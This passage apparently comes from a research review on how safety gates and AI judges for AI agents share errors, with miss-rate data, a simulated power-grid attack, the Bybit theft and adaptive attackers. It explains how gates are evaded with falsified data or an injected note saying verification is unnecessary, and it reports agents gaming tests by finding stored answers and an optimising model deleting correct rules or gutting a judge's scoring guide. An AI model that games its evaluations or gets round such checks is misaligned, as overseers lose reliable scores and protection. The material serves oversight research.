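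The table compares two pairs of gates on the 560 unsafe actions.

| Gates | Separate misses | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 | 59 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 | 59 |

The rules missed 13.4% of the unsafe actions, and the Opus and Haiku judges each missed 10.5%. Together, the rules and Opus missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. Opus and Haiku together missed 5.2%, almost five times the predicted 1.1%. The minimum bound of 10.5% holds for both pairs, but a company using only that bound would have no reason to prefer the rules and Opus, which together missed a quarter as many unsafe actions as the two judges.

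### Counting layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent gates, all with the same typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real gates do. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two gates is the square root of their product. The number of layers is then

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

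If two gates fail independently, their joint miss rate is g², where g is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates, so the effective number of independent gates, n, is 2. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.0518, so n is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. A second Claude judge therefore adds about a third of what an independent gate would add.

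The count has a floor because the joint miss rate can't exceed the lowest separate rate. The floor is ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g), which equals 1 when the gates are equally accurate and rises as their accuracy diverges. Suppose one gate misses 2% of unsafe actions and another misses 50%, including everything the better gate misses. The second gate is useless as a backup, but g is 0.10 and the pair scores 1.70. A count of 1.7 can therefore result from two fairly independent gates or from one good gate and one redundant gate. Yang reports the floor beside each count so that readers can tell which. For the two pairs above, the floors are 1.06 and 1.00.

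### When a gate asks for human review

The gates could also return a "review" verdict, which refers the action to a person. The figures above count a review as a catch. Yang also reports a stricter count, in which only a block is a catch.

Whether reviews count as catches matters most for the OpenAI judge, which returned "review" on 47 of the 560 unsafe actions. The other gates did so between 2 and 17 times. If reviews count, the OpenAI judge misses only 8 actions, or 1.4%, and is by far the most accurate gate. Under the strict count it misses 55, or 9.8%, which is barely better than Opus. A company that quoted the lowest miss rate as its bound would therefore report a figure about seven times as high under the strict count. The lower figure holds only if somebody reads the referred actions and stops the unsafe ones, and Yang had no data on whether people would.

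By Yang's reckoning, the convention reversed five conclusions:

- **Accuracy:** the best judge became an ordinary one under the strict count.
- **Correlation:** its errors had seemed only weakly correlated with those of the other judges (0.15 to 0.25), but the correlations rose to at least 0.33.
- **Value as a fourth judge:** it caught 13 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, not 21.
- **Mixing vendors:** the apparent advantage of pairing it with a Claude judge halved.
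- **Rules against judges:** pairs that included the rules beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons instead of 6.

Some of these are changes of degree more than reversals. But counting reviews as catches flattered the judge that referred most actions every time.

### Mixing vendors and adding accurate gates

Under the strict count, a pair of Claude judges amounts to 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and a Claude judge paired with the OpenAI judge amounts to 1.34 to 1.44. This small gain is uncertain because the OpenAI verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version. Yang therefore tested a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, and logged the model that answered each request. Pairing it with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, so mixing vendors brought no clear benefit. Pairing the rules with any one of the four original judges gave 1.86 to 2.09.

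A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it improved a combination of gates. Under the strict count, the three Claude judges together let through 32 unsafe actions. Adding the OpenAI judge, which missed 55 by itself, reduced this to 19. Adding the rules instead reduced it to 4, although the rules missed 78 by themselves.

Yang then gave the rules an extra pack for cloud computing, which cut the number of actions they missed on their own from 78 to 62. No combination of the rules with three judges caught any more actions. Almost all of the pack's new catches were in the collection of cloud and infrastructure actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. On that collection, the rules and the OpenAI judge together still let through the same seven actions, but their layer count fell from 1.96 to 1.71 because the rules had become more accurate without reducing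 this overlap. The count measures how far errors coincide, so a company that used it as a safety score would have rejected a harmless improvement.

### How much weight the results can bear

No attacker adapted to the gates in this study, so the joint miss rates apply only to actions like those in the collections. Even without an attacker, the rules' miss rate rose from about 6% to 52.9% in the cloud collection. A gate that misses half of the unsafe actions lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their errors are independent.

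Yang's study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but it did not establish that they are independent. Seven joint misses in 560 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice what independence predicts. None of the four pairs passed a test Yang had set in advance, which required the odds of a miss by the rules to change by less than a factor of two when the judge also missed.

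The result was less favourable on a collection of risky shell commands from another research team. Under the strict count, the rules missed 431 of 558 commands and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The overlap between the rules' misses and each judge's was roughly halfway between the overlap expected from independent errors and the maximum possible. With miss rates this high, the lower Fréchet limit also matters, because the rules and the best judge had to miss at least 431 + 336 − 558 = 209 of the same commands.

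Part of the overlap between judges comes from actions that are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee gave the same explanation for why programs written by isolated teams fail together. Yang estimated the size of this effect by rating each action's difficulty by the mistakes of gates outside the pair. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which gates supplied the rating and how reviews were counted. The remainder could reflect something the judges share, such as training data, or difficulty that the ratings missed. Yang also checked whether disguised commands tended to fool two judges at once and found the opposite tendency, but there were very few cases.

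The separate miss rates were less stable than the overlap. With reviews counted as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 unsafe actions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions. Miss counts also varied with collection conditions. Verdicts recorded as coming from the same version of Opus contained 48 misses in one collection and 72 in another. In the main run, an older version of Opus answered 50 of 112 batches, and for 36 of them, only a log of which model had replied revealed this. Throughout these changes, pairs of judges stayed well below pairs that included the rules. If a company relied on the minimum of the separate miss rates, measured 21 misses, and then received a different model under the same name, its bound could be several times too low.

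Safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training, are harder to compare. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) could not attribute shared failures among seven safeguards to particular pairs.

### Shared mistakes across language models

Errors also overlap among language models more broadly, not just among judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both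 got wrong, although no public information connects the two models.

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, by 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 points on another, after adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even across companies. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

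These percentages can't be used as joint miss rates. Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong can still choose different answers, so it is informative when they choose the same one. But two gates that can only approve or block will always agree when both miss an unsafe action. The important quantity for gates is how often both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues deliberately set aside by looking only at questions that both models got wrong.

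Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also includes how often models are right or wrong together. It starts from the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two gates are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If both are wrong on 5% of cases instead, they agree on 90%, and the similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For questions with more than two answers, the full measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each answer.

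Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. This was partly because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves, but the preference remained after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

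### What a panel of judges is worth

Both 2025 studies predate today's models, but later work has found the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics to convert it into a number of independent votes:

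effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

With k = 9 judges, this gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

The other eight judges still help under an all-must-pass rule. The best judge was wrong on 282 items (28.2%), while all nine were wrong on only 51 (5.1%), so the panel would reduce harm by about four-fifths if harm required every judge to be wrong. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, so multiplying the judges' error rates would still seriously understate the risk. On Yang's measure, the nine judges count as about 2.6 layers.

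Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and an independent panel's, or 14% with a finer scale. Yang's share is much higher, possibly because Kohli rated difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, while Yang used the mistakes of other gates. The items people disagree about may not be the ones models get wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

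Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often the whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and measures how often every model is wrong on the same question, in which case no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. It finds that estimates based on pairwise correlation put this rate between 2.5 and 8.3 times too low in open-ended mathematics, coding and science.

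### Why a different model family helps so little

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. They compared 15 models from five families on five sets of claims, using the formula

P(both accept) = p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)),

where p1 and p2 are the rates at which the models accept false claims and r is the correlation between their errors. The second term is the covariance from the earlier bounds, written in terms of the correlation.

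The study mostly used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so model family was a poor guide to which pair would be safest.

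Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will then both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A company that switches to a less accurate model for the sake of diversity can therefore easily increase shared errors. Compared with written answers, probes reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated.

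Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. They showed the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives only a lower limit on the rate of shared errors, because two models that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one can't be told apart from two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the best possible upper limit without labels is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which in most of their tests was far too high to be useful. A company that wants to claim a low joint miss rate therefore needs labelled cases.

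*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests that using a model from another vendor may not be enough to avoid shared errors. The vendors' training procedures will differ, but their models have usually learned from much of the same public data. Fixed rules and formal proofs don't share that source of error for the faults they cover. This fits Yang's results, but Ghanem presents it as an argument with hypotheses to test, and has not measured how much of the overlap in errors comes from shared data.

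### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

The studies so far counted errors on known cases. Nobody can do this for techniques meant to control AI systems far more capable than today's, so Dung and Mai reasoned about how such techniques might fail. They considered seven:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model supplies the ratings, guided by written principles.
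- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn more than the supervisor knows.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
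- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and the combined results train a stronger one.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. The table below rearranges their ratings.

| Condition | Techniques rated vulnerable | Rated unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
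| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
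| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is risky. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering because, by their ratings, the two share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation. But they knew of no highly capable general system that used debate, and it is uncertain whether the two techniques would work together.

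Some of the ratings are based on experiments. For example, models trained with human feedback misbehaved broadly after researchers trained them further to write insecure code. Most of the other ratings are predictions, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Some of their ratings also conflict with their explanations. They rate iterated amplification as safe from faked good behaviour and collusion, but write that its AI systems may be prone to both. They rate Scientist AI as unclear on extreme abilities, but conclude in their discussion that it is vulnerable. If the ratings were changed to match the explanations, iterated amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines their claim that it and Scientist AI have the fewest.

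Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail separately. Suppose a dangerous condition has a 10% chance of arising. If it does, each technique independently has a 30% chance of failing, and otherwise neither fails. Each technique then has a 3% chance of failure overall, and both fail with a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9%. This is ten times the product of the separate rates but less than a third of the 3% minimum bound. The ratings don't include the probability that such a condition arises or the probability that each technique fails when it does, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from them.

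Alignment techniques also differ from gates in that most of them change the model itself, while a gate examines an action without changing the agent that proposed it. Dung and Mai warn that representation engineering, when combined with training, might teach a model to deceive more effectively. Adding it could then make the other techniques more likely to fail, so the theorem that an extra gate can't increase wrongful approvals doesn't apply.

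## When every check relies on the same evidence or the same judge

Two AI judges may share many of their errors, but each usually catches some of what the other misses. A shared adjudicator is one person, model or procedure that decides whether several supposedly separate justifications succeed. A company that uses one for all its safety justifications loses the protection of a second judge. If the adjudicator's verdicts are worthless, every justification that depends on them is worthless too.

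### What a shared adjudicator adds to the doubt

Suppose a company has three redundant justifications for releasing an AI agent: tests, a code review and a trial with a few customers. Any one would be enough to show that the agent is safe. The doubts about them are 5%, 3% and 2%, and are independent. However, the same language model marks the tests, reviews the code and reads the trial records. Let c be the probability that this model is unsound, meaning that its verdicts carry no information and none of the three justifications supports the release.

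All three justifications fail if the model is unsound, which has probability c. They also all fail if the model is sound, which has probability 1 − c, and each justification happens to fail for its own reasons. If d1, d2 and d3 are the doubts about the justifications when the model is sound, then

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × d1 × d2 × d3.

With c at 10%, this gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.00003 = 0.100027, or just over 10%. The weakest-of-several rule gives a doubt of 5%, half the correct figure, even though the rule is normally cautious for redundant justifications like these. The Fréchet upper bound, calculated from the smallest doubt, would be 2%.

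The bound is still correct, but the company applied it to the wrong doubts, because 5%, 3% and 2% apply only if the model is sound. Including the 10% chance that it is unsound raises the doubt about the tests to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, and the other two doubts to 12.7% and 11.8%. The smallest of these, 11.8%, is above the joint figure of 10%, as the bound requires.

Adding more justifications judged by the same model can't bring the total below c. A fourth one with a doubt of 1% would lower the total only from 10.0027% to 10.00003%. Halving c would nearly halve the total. Having somebody else assess the customer trial would help even more. If that person's judgment had an independent 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three justifications fail would drop to about 1.2%.

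When Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in a side-claim, they are using the same formula, with c as the doubt about the side-claim.

The formula gives the chance that the company has no valid justification, which can differ from the chance that the agent is unsafe. If the model's verdicts carry no information, the company should return to the doubt it had about the agent's safety before it saw them. If that doubt was 30%, the possibility of an unsound model adds 3 percentage points to the doubt about the agent, and the 5% from the weakest-of-several rule is high enough. If it was 60%, that possibility adds 6 points, and 5% is too low.

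The company should also estimate c after seeing the verdicts. Suppose an unsound model approves everything, while a sound one rejects at least one of the three justifications half the time. If the company first thought there was a 10% chance the model was unsound, it should raise that estimate to about 18% once the model has approved all three.

### A power grid with falsified readings

Checks can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured this effect in a simulated local electricity network with 26 solar installations. An AI agent proposes to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A gate predicts the new voltage with a computer model of the network and blocks the request if the prediction is more than 5% above normal. The gate also runs statistical tests for bad data.

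The agent and the gate start from the same estimate of the network's current state. That estimate depends partly on readings that the solar equipment sends through its vendors' online services. If an attacker falsifies those readings, the same error may lead the agent to make an unsafe request and the gate to approve it.

Xia tested 1,654 cases, with requests deliberately close to the voltage limit, and hid the true state of the network from the gates. The gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in the attack set if it had been given accurate data, but it approved 95% of them when the data was false. The table shows how additions to this gate changed the result.

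| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests rejected with accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence only | 95% | 3% |
| With a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| With a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| With a second request for readings from the solar equipment | 94% | 3% |
| With independent meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| With independent meters used to recheck the limit, and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

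Asking the solar equipment for its readings again barely helped, because the attacker could give the same false answer twice. A stricter limit helped only by blocking most of the useful work. The most successful gate used smart meters that the attacker did not control, at four points near the proposed change. It added the predicted rise in voltage to each meter's reading and checked the result against the limit. It also tried part of the request and compared the network's response with the prediction, but this step made almost no difference against false data.

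Rejecting 22% of safe requests is a real drawback, but the rate is high partly because every safe request in the test was within 1% of the voltage limit. Further from the limit, the meter check almost never rejects anything, so an operator could reserve it for close decisions.

The benefit also depended on how the gate used the meters. Xia fed the same four readings into the estimate of the network's state instead of using them to recheck the limit. With both methods set to reject about 10% of safe requests, the estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct check let through 8%. The estimator weighed the meters against the false readings, so the meters typically removed only about a sixth of the error. Giving less weight to all the solar data reduced the 32% to about 10%, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled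 only one company's solar equipment, this reweighted estimate did better than the direct check.

Xia then tailored attacks to each gate. At first, these got 87% of unsafe requests past the gate with independent meters, because its prediction of the voltage rise still relied on falsified data even though the meter readings were genuine. After Xia changed the prediction to use the operator's own settings, tailored attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through the independent gate and 78% through the estimator that had the same meter readings.

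Evidence that is independent of one fault may not be independent of another. The network's records show which of three electrical phases each installation is connected to, and the meters' labels come from the same records. When the records were wrong, the gate with shared evidence approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the gate with independent meters and the trial step still approved 12%. When there is no attacker, though, the solar equipment's own readings are accurate, and requesting them again is nearly as informative as reading the meters.

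Xia also put Claude models in the agent's role and gave them access to the independent meters. Without a gate, they read the meters in at least 89% of runs, and when given only false data, they never approved an unsafe request in full. But when the data included a note saying verification was unnecessary, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. In a later test, the agents could call the independent gate as a tool, and they did so in at least 93% of runs. Requiring them to use it did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were requests the gate had wrongly approved.

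The results all come from one simulated network, with an attacker limited to certain kinds of attack, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real grid. But the difference between 95% and 3.1% is too large to be chance, and every gate that used the meters relied on the same readings.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.4 billion in the cryptocurrency ether and related tokens from the exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the funds in a cold wallet, which holds cryptocurrency offline, and several people had to approve each transfer. This is an all-must-pass rule in which the checks are people. It protects the company if one signer is dishonest or careless, as long as another signer can see that something is wrong.

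The signers thought they were approving a transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) quotes posts by Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, saying that all the signers saw the correct destination on their screens. The web address also appeared to be Safe's, the company that provided the wallet software. The transaction they actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

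Bybit hired outside investigators, including the security firm Sygnia. Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure and found no sign that Bybit's systems had been compromised, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the investigators found the code on the machines of all three signers. Somebody removed the code from Safe's servers two minutes after the attack.

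Bybit (2025) said that its infrastructure was secure and that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to deceive the signers. Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published a statement in which the wallet team confirmed that attackers had compromised a developer's machine, but said outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's source code or smart contracts, the programs that control the wallets. These statements can all be true. The theft did not require a forged signature or a flaw in the contracts, because the signers gave genuine signatures while all looking at the same false display.

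Suppose each signer would wrongly approve one bad transaction in 100 when the display is accurate. Three independent signers would all approve the same bad transaction only once in a million. But if the display is false in one case in 1,000 and everybody believes it, all the signers will approve about one bad transaction in 1,000, however many there are. That figure assumes false displays are no more common during an attack, but attackers who control the display can show signers whatever seems most likely to win approval.

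The signers did have another source of evidence, since the hardware devices that held their keys could display transaction details separately from the website. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert saying the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Blockworks reports that Zhou, the last to sign, admitted he had not fully checked the details on his. A signer who had fully checked them might have stopped the theft.

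Individual carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. Blockworks describes signing without a full check as a long-standing industry problem, and Safe called the difficulty of verifying transactions an "ecosystem-wide challenge". A second display provides little protection if people can't easily understand what it shows.

### One reviewer and one test oracle

A safety case is usually drawn as a tree, which can hide the fact that the person who approved evidence on one branch also approved most of the evidence on the others. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) took up this problem after a team that had already issued its safety case discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment.

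Hobbs and his co-authors built an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. They labelled the evidence with details such as its author, approver, time of approval and the equipment used. A program searching for suspicious patterns found that a reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page verification report within three hours of its submission. The program reduced confidence in all her other approvals and recalculated the whole case. Because she had approved almost all the verification reports, confidence in the main claim fell by 67.68%. If the fall is proportional, confidence of 90% would drop to about 29%.

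That number looks more precise than it is, because it depends on the confidence values in an illustrative safety case. A reviewer may also have approved a report quickly for an innocent reason, such as having already read an earlier draft. Hobbs and colleagues treat their input values as starting points and use the result to decide what to check. A company that found this pattern could ask another engineer to recheck some of the reports. That would cost far less than commissioning new tests, which the same reviewer might then approve.

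In software testing, the shared judge is often the test oracle. If one oracle judges thousands of tests, a mistake in it can hide the same fault every time. An incorrect specification can cause errors in both the program and the oracle, as in Littlewood and Wright's network.

Bloomfield and Rushby model this with a Bayesian network that connects the specification, the system, the oracle and the test result. In their example, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. An oracle derived from a correct specification is usually right, while one derived from an incorrect specification is almost always wrong. A faulty system then passes its tests 33% of the time.

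They add a check on the specification's testability, meaning how likely it is that tests based on the specification will reveal whether it is correct. If the team runs the tests only when this check gives a favourable result, the tests accept 13% of faulty systems instead of 33%. This is because, with their inputs, the check reduces the share of faulty-system cases in which the oracle is wrong from about 35% to about 10%. The check sometimes errs, giving an unfavourable result for 5% of correct specifications and a favourable one for 20% of incorrect ones.

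Bloomfield and Rushby say that they invented the probabilities, so the example illustrates a mechanism but does not measure its size. They also print a 30% chance that a wrong oracle will pass a faulty system, but their results match 86%. With the printed value, checking the specification first would reduce acceptance of faulty systems from about 14% to 8%, a smaller reduction than they report.

### One AI model as the whole panel

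Copies of one language model are not separate judges, even if they have different job titles. Barrett and colleagues needed probabilities for doubts about a safety case, such as the chance that cyber risks would develop faster than developers could monitor them. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everybody's answers and then revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini acting as experts in 40 roles, including economists, policy analysts and futurists.

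The panel had up to five rounds to reach a consensus, and the final average gave more weight to experts whose answers changed little between rounds. Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times for each doubt. The average estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points across runs, which they cite as evidence of consistency, but an error in the underlying model would recur just as consistently.

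Suppose the model's estimates are 20 points too low on some question, and each expert's answer also varies randomly by about 10 points. Averaging 50 answers reduces the random variation to about 1.4 points, which makes the final figure look precise, but it is still 20 points too low.

Some evidence supports the panel. Barrett and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers, and its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters, even though the humans may have had several months' more information. The panel was also more likely to be wrong when its experts disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Disagreement between copies of one model may therefore reveal some uncertainty.

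However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. Someone who gives every event in a set a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated if 40% of them occur. Calibration on public forecasting questions is also limited evidence about judgements on AI safety. The panel gave a low probability to only one of eight doubts, assigning 19% to the possibility that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. If GPT-4o-mini misjudges that question, all 50 experts probably do too. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts, who could correct such an error if they formed their views before seeing the model's.

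The same difficulty arises when different organisations use one model. Ghanem points out that verification standards require technical, managerial and financial independence between a system's builders and its checkers, but two companies could meet all three requirements and still license the same model. Ghanem proposes measuring independence by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the unrelated ones, the ratio is 3, and a miss rate measured on the unrelated flaws would be a third of the actual rate for this builder. A human reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion may lose independence in the same way.

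Errors in a shared judge do more damage when a company uses the judge's scores to improve the system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such a process, mostly for legal and commercial documents. One AI model rewrote another's instructions, and the process kept changes that raised the score. All the agents and judges came from one model family. In one case, agents scored 100% because they had found stored copies of the answers, while their true success rate was 68%. Taking the lowest score across the tests would not have revealed the problem, because the agents had passed every test.

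In another case, the software that loaded human reviewers' decisions had reversed some of them, and the optimising model deleted correct compliance rules so that the system would agree with the reversed decisions. In a third case, the optimising model was meant to improve an AI judge of code quality, but it replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, so the test software recorded the default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. That default was closer to the average human rating than the original judge's scores were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the process selected the broken version.

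Not all these errors began with the judge, but the process relied on a single score to decide whether the system had improved. Wahi now lets fixed checks reject a change even if an AI judge approves it, and no component may both propose a change and apply it. An AI judge still decides what fixed rules can't, such as whether an instruction states a general principle or merely repeats an example. Wahi acknowledges that AI judges are the only practical way to assess meaning on a large scale. For the code-quality tests, a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 collections of code because the team had no other benchmark. The report covers small sets of tests run by one team, so it shows that these failures occur but not how common they are.

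### When a common judge is worth having

A shared judge can apply one standard to every case and may have expertise that nobody else has. How the justifications combine partly determines whether these benefits outweigh the dependence that sharing a judge creates. The table uses the same three doubts as before (5%, 3% and 2%) and gives every judge a 10% chance of being unsound.

| How the justifications combine | Doubt with one judge for all three | Doubt with three independent judges |
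|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| All three are required | 18.7% | 34.2% |

If three justifications are redundant, it is much better to have a different judge assess each one, because all three judges would have to fail. A single judge is better when the argument requires all three premises, since using three judges gives three chances that one is unreliable. A company might therefore reasonably have one expert review every step in a chain of reasoning and someone else assess a separate argument for the same conclusion.

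One expert can also be a better judge of redundant justifications than several less qualified people. Suppose the expert's judgment has a 1% chance of being unsound, while three less qualified judges each have a 20% chance. If the three judges' errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%, slightly lower than the expert's. But if there is also a 5% chance that one misunderstanding misleads all three, their joint doubt is more than 5%, and the company should choose the expert. The 1% figure is hard to support with evidence, though. An expert's record of agreeing with earlier decisions doesn't help if the same expert made them.

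Consistency is most useful for comparisons. If a judge gives every system ten points too many, it will still rank them correctly, whereas separate judges with different standards might not. But a company that releases any system scoring at least 80 would accept systems that deserve only 70. The ranking can also be wrong if the judge favours some systems. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models that resembled them.

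Xia's experiments show the value and limits of a good common checker. When the data was false, a simple program that trusted the shared estimate carried out all 52 unsafe requests, while a program that acted only with the independent gate's approval carried out one. When the records of the electrical phases were wrong, the gate reduced violations only from 18 to 10 out of 50 unsafe requests, because it relied on the same records.

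## When inputs are chosen to pass every check

A miss rate is an average over a set of unsafe inputs, such as the commands a company used to test its gates. It is a poor guide to the risk from an adaptive attacker, someone who chooses inputs based on the defences in place. Such an attacker will look for the few inputs that every check misses instead of sending typical ones.

### An overlap of one in 100,000

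Suppose a company puts three filters in front of an AI model to stop requests for help with serious crimes. Each filter misses 1% of ordinary unsafe requests, and one in 100,000 gets past all three. That is ten times the rate expected if the filters failed independently, though the minimum bound of 1% still looks very cautious. But someone who has found a request that all three filters miss will get through every time they use it.

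The bound itself hasn't failed. Each filter misses 100% of this person's requests, so the lowest of the three miss rates is also 100%. The company went wrong by applying rates from one set of requests to another. Even a few such people can make a large difference. If 2% of all unsafe requests come from people who know how to hit the overlap, the joint miss rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.02,

which is twice the company's bound and about 2,000 times the rate it measured.

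The company has an average-case guarantee, which limits the share of inputs that get through if they come from a particular source. Against an attacker it needs a worst-case guarantee, which covers every input in a stated set, whoever chooses it. For example, if a payment system can't transfer more than £1,000 at a time, no wording of a request can produce a larger transfer. Testing a sample usually can't provide a worst-case guarantee, because an attacker needs only one request that gets through, and even about 300,000 trials without a joint miss would show only that the overlap was smaller than one in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

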